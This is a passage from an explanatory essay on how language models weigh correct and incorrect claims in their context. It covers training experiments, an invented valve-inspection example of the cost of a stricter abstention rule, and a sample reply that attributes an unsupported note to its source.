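Mixed training raised accuracy under wrong assertions by 41 points. Some of that gain came from practice on the questions, since standard training also raised accuracy by 11 points. However, mixed training lowered accuracy under correct assertions by 7 points. When Qwen was wrong on its own and a source gave the right answer, it accepted the correction 92% of the time before training and 65% of the time after mixed training. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little.

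Whether mixed training improves answers overall depends on how often assertions are right. Standard training is 7 points better if all assertions are right, and mixed training is 30 points better if all are wrong. The two break even when about 81% of assertions are right. In a maintenance file whose notes are right 95% of the time, mixed training would make the answers worse on average.

Both models were small. They had to choose an option, so the training taught them to stick to their own knowledge rather than to abstain. A model trained this way might have no relevant knowledge to use when it reads the valve note. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", which is closer to what a model should do with the valve file. Their models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Tests that reward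 abstaining on open questions might give developers more reason to work on this, though the tests would also need to penalise needless abstentions.

### The price of a stricter rule

An invented example shows these drawbacks together. For each of 200 inspection files, a plant asks a language model which test failed. The report names the failed test in 100 files. In the other 100, the report leaves the question open, but a note names a test, correctly in 80 files and wrongly in 20. The model first answers freely, and then the plant tells it to abstain unless it is certain that the report settles the question.

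| Invented example | Files | Answered at first | Answered under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report names the test | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Report open, note correct | 80 | 72 | 24 |
| Report open, note wrong | 20 | 18 | 6 |

If every answer taken from a report is right, the stricter rule prevents 12 false answers, but the plant also loses 63 correct ones, 48 from notes and 15 that the reports plainly contained. The rule is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 5.25 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That could easily be true if the answer decides whether a valve goes back into service, but it is less likely if a mechanic only uses the answer to decide where to look first.

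The rule stops two-thirds of both the wrong notes and the correct ones, because nothing in the files distinguishes them. A better instruction or a more capable model might recover the 15 lost answers from the reports, but neither can separate the correct notes from the wrong ones without further evidence.

The plant can avoid most of this trade-off by letting the model repeat a note as long as it names the note as the source. The user then still sees the 80 correct notes, and the model doesn't present the 20 wrong ones as fact. Such replies are longer, and people may skip the qualification. A program that accepts only "pressure" or "leak" would need another field for the source, and Hu's experiments showed how easily a later summary can drop a warning. But for a person asking about one valve, a good reply takes only a few sentences:

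> The inspection report doesn't specify which of the two tests failed. An unsigned note in the file names the pressure test, but I found nothing else there to support it. The test log would show which one failed, or you could ask the mechanic who ran the tests.
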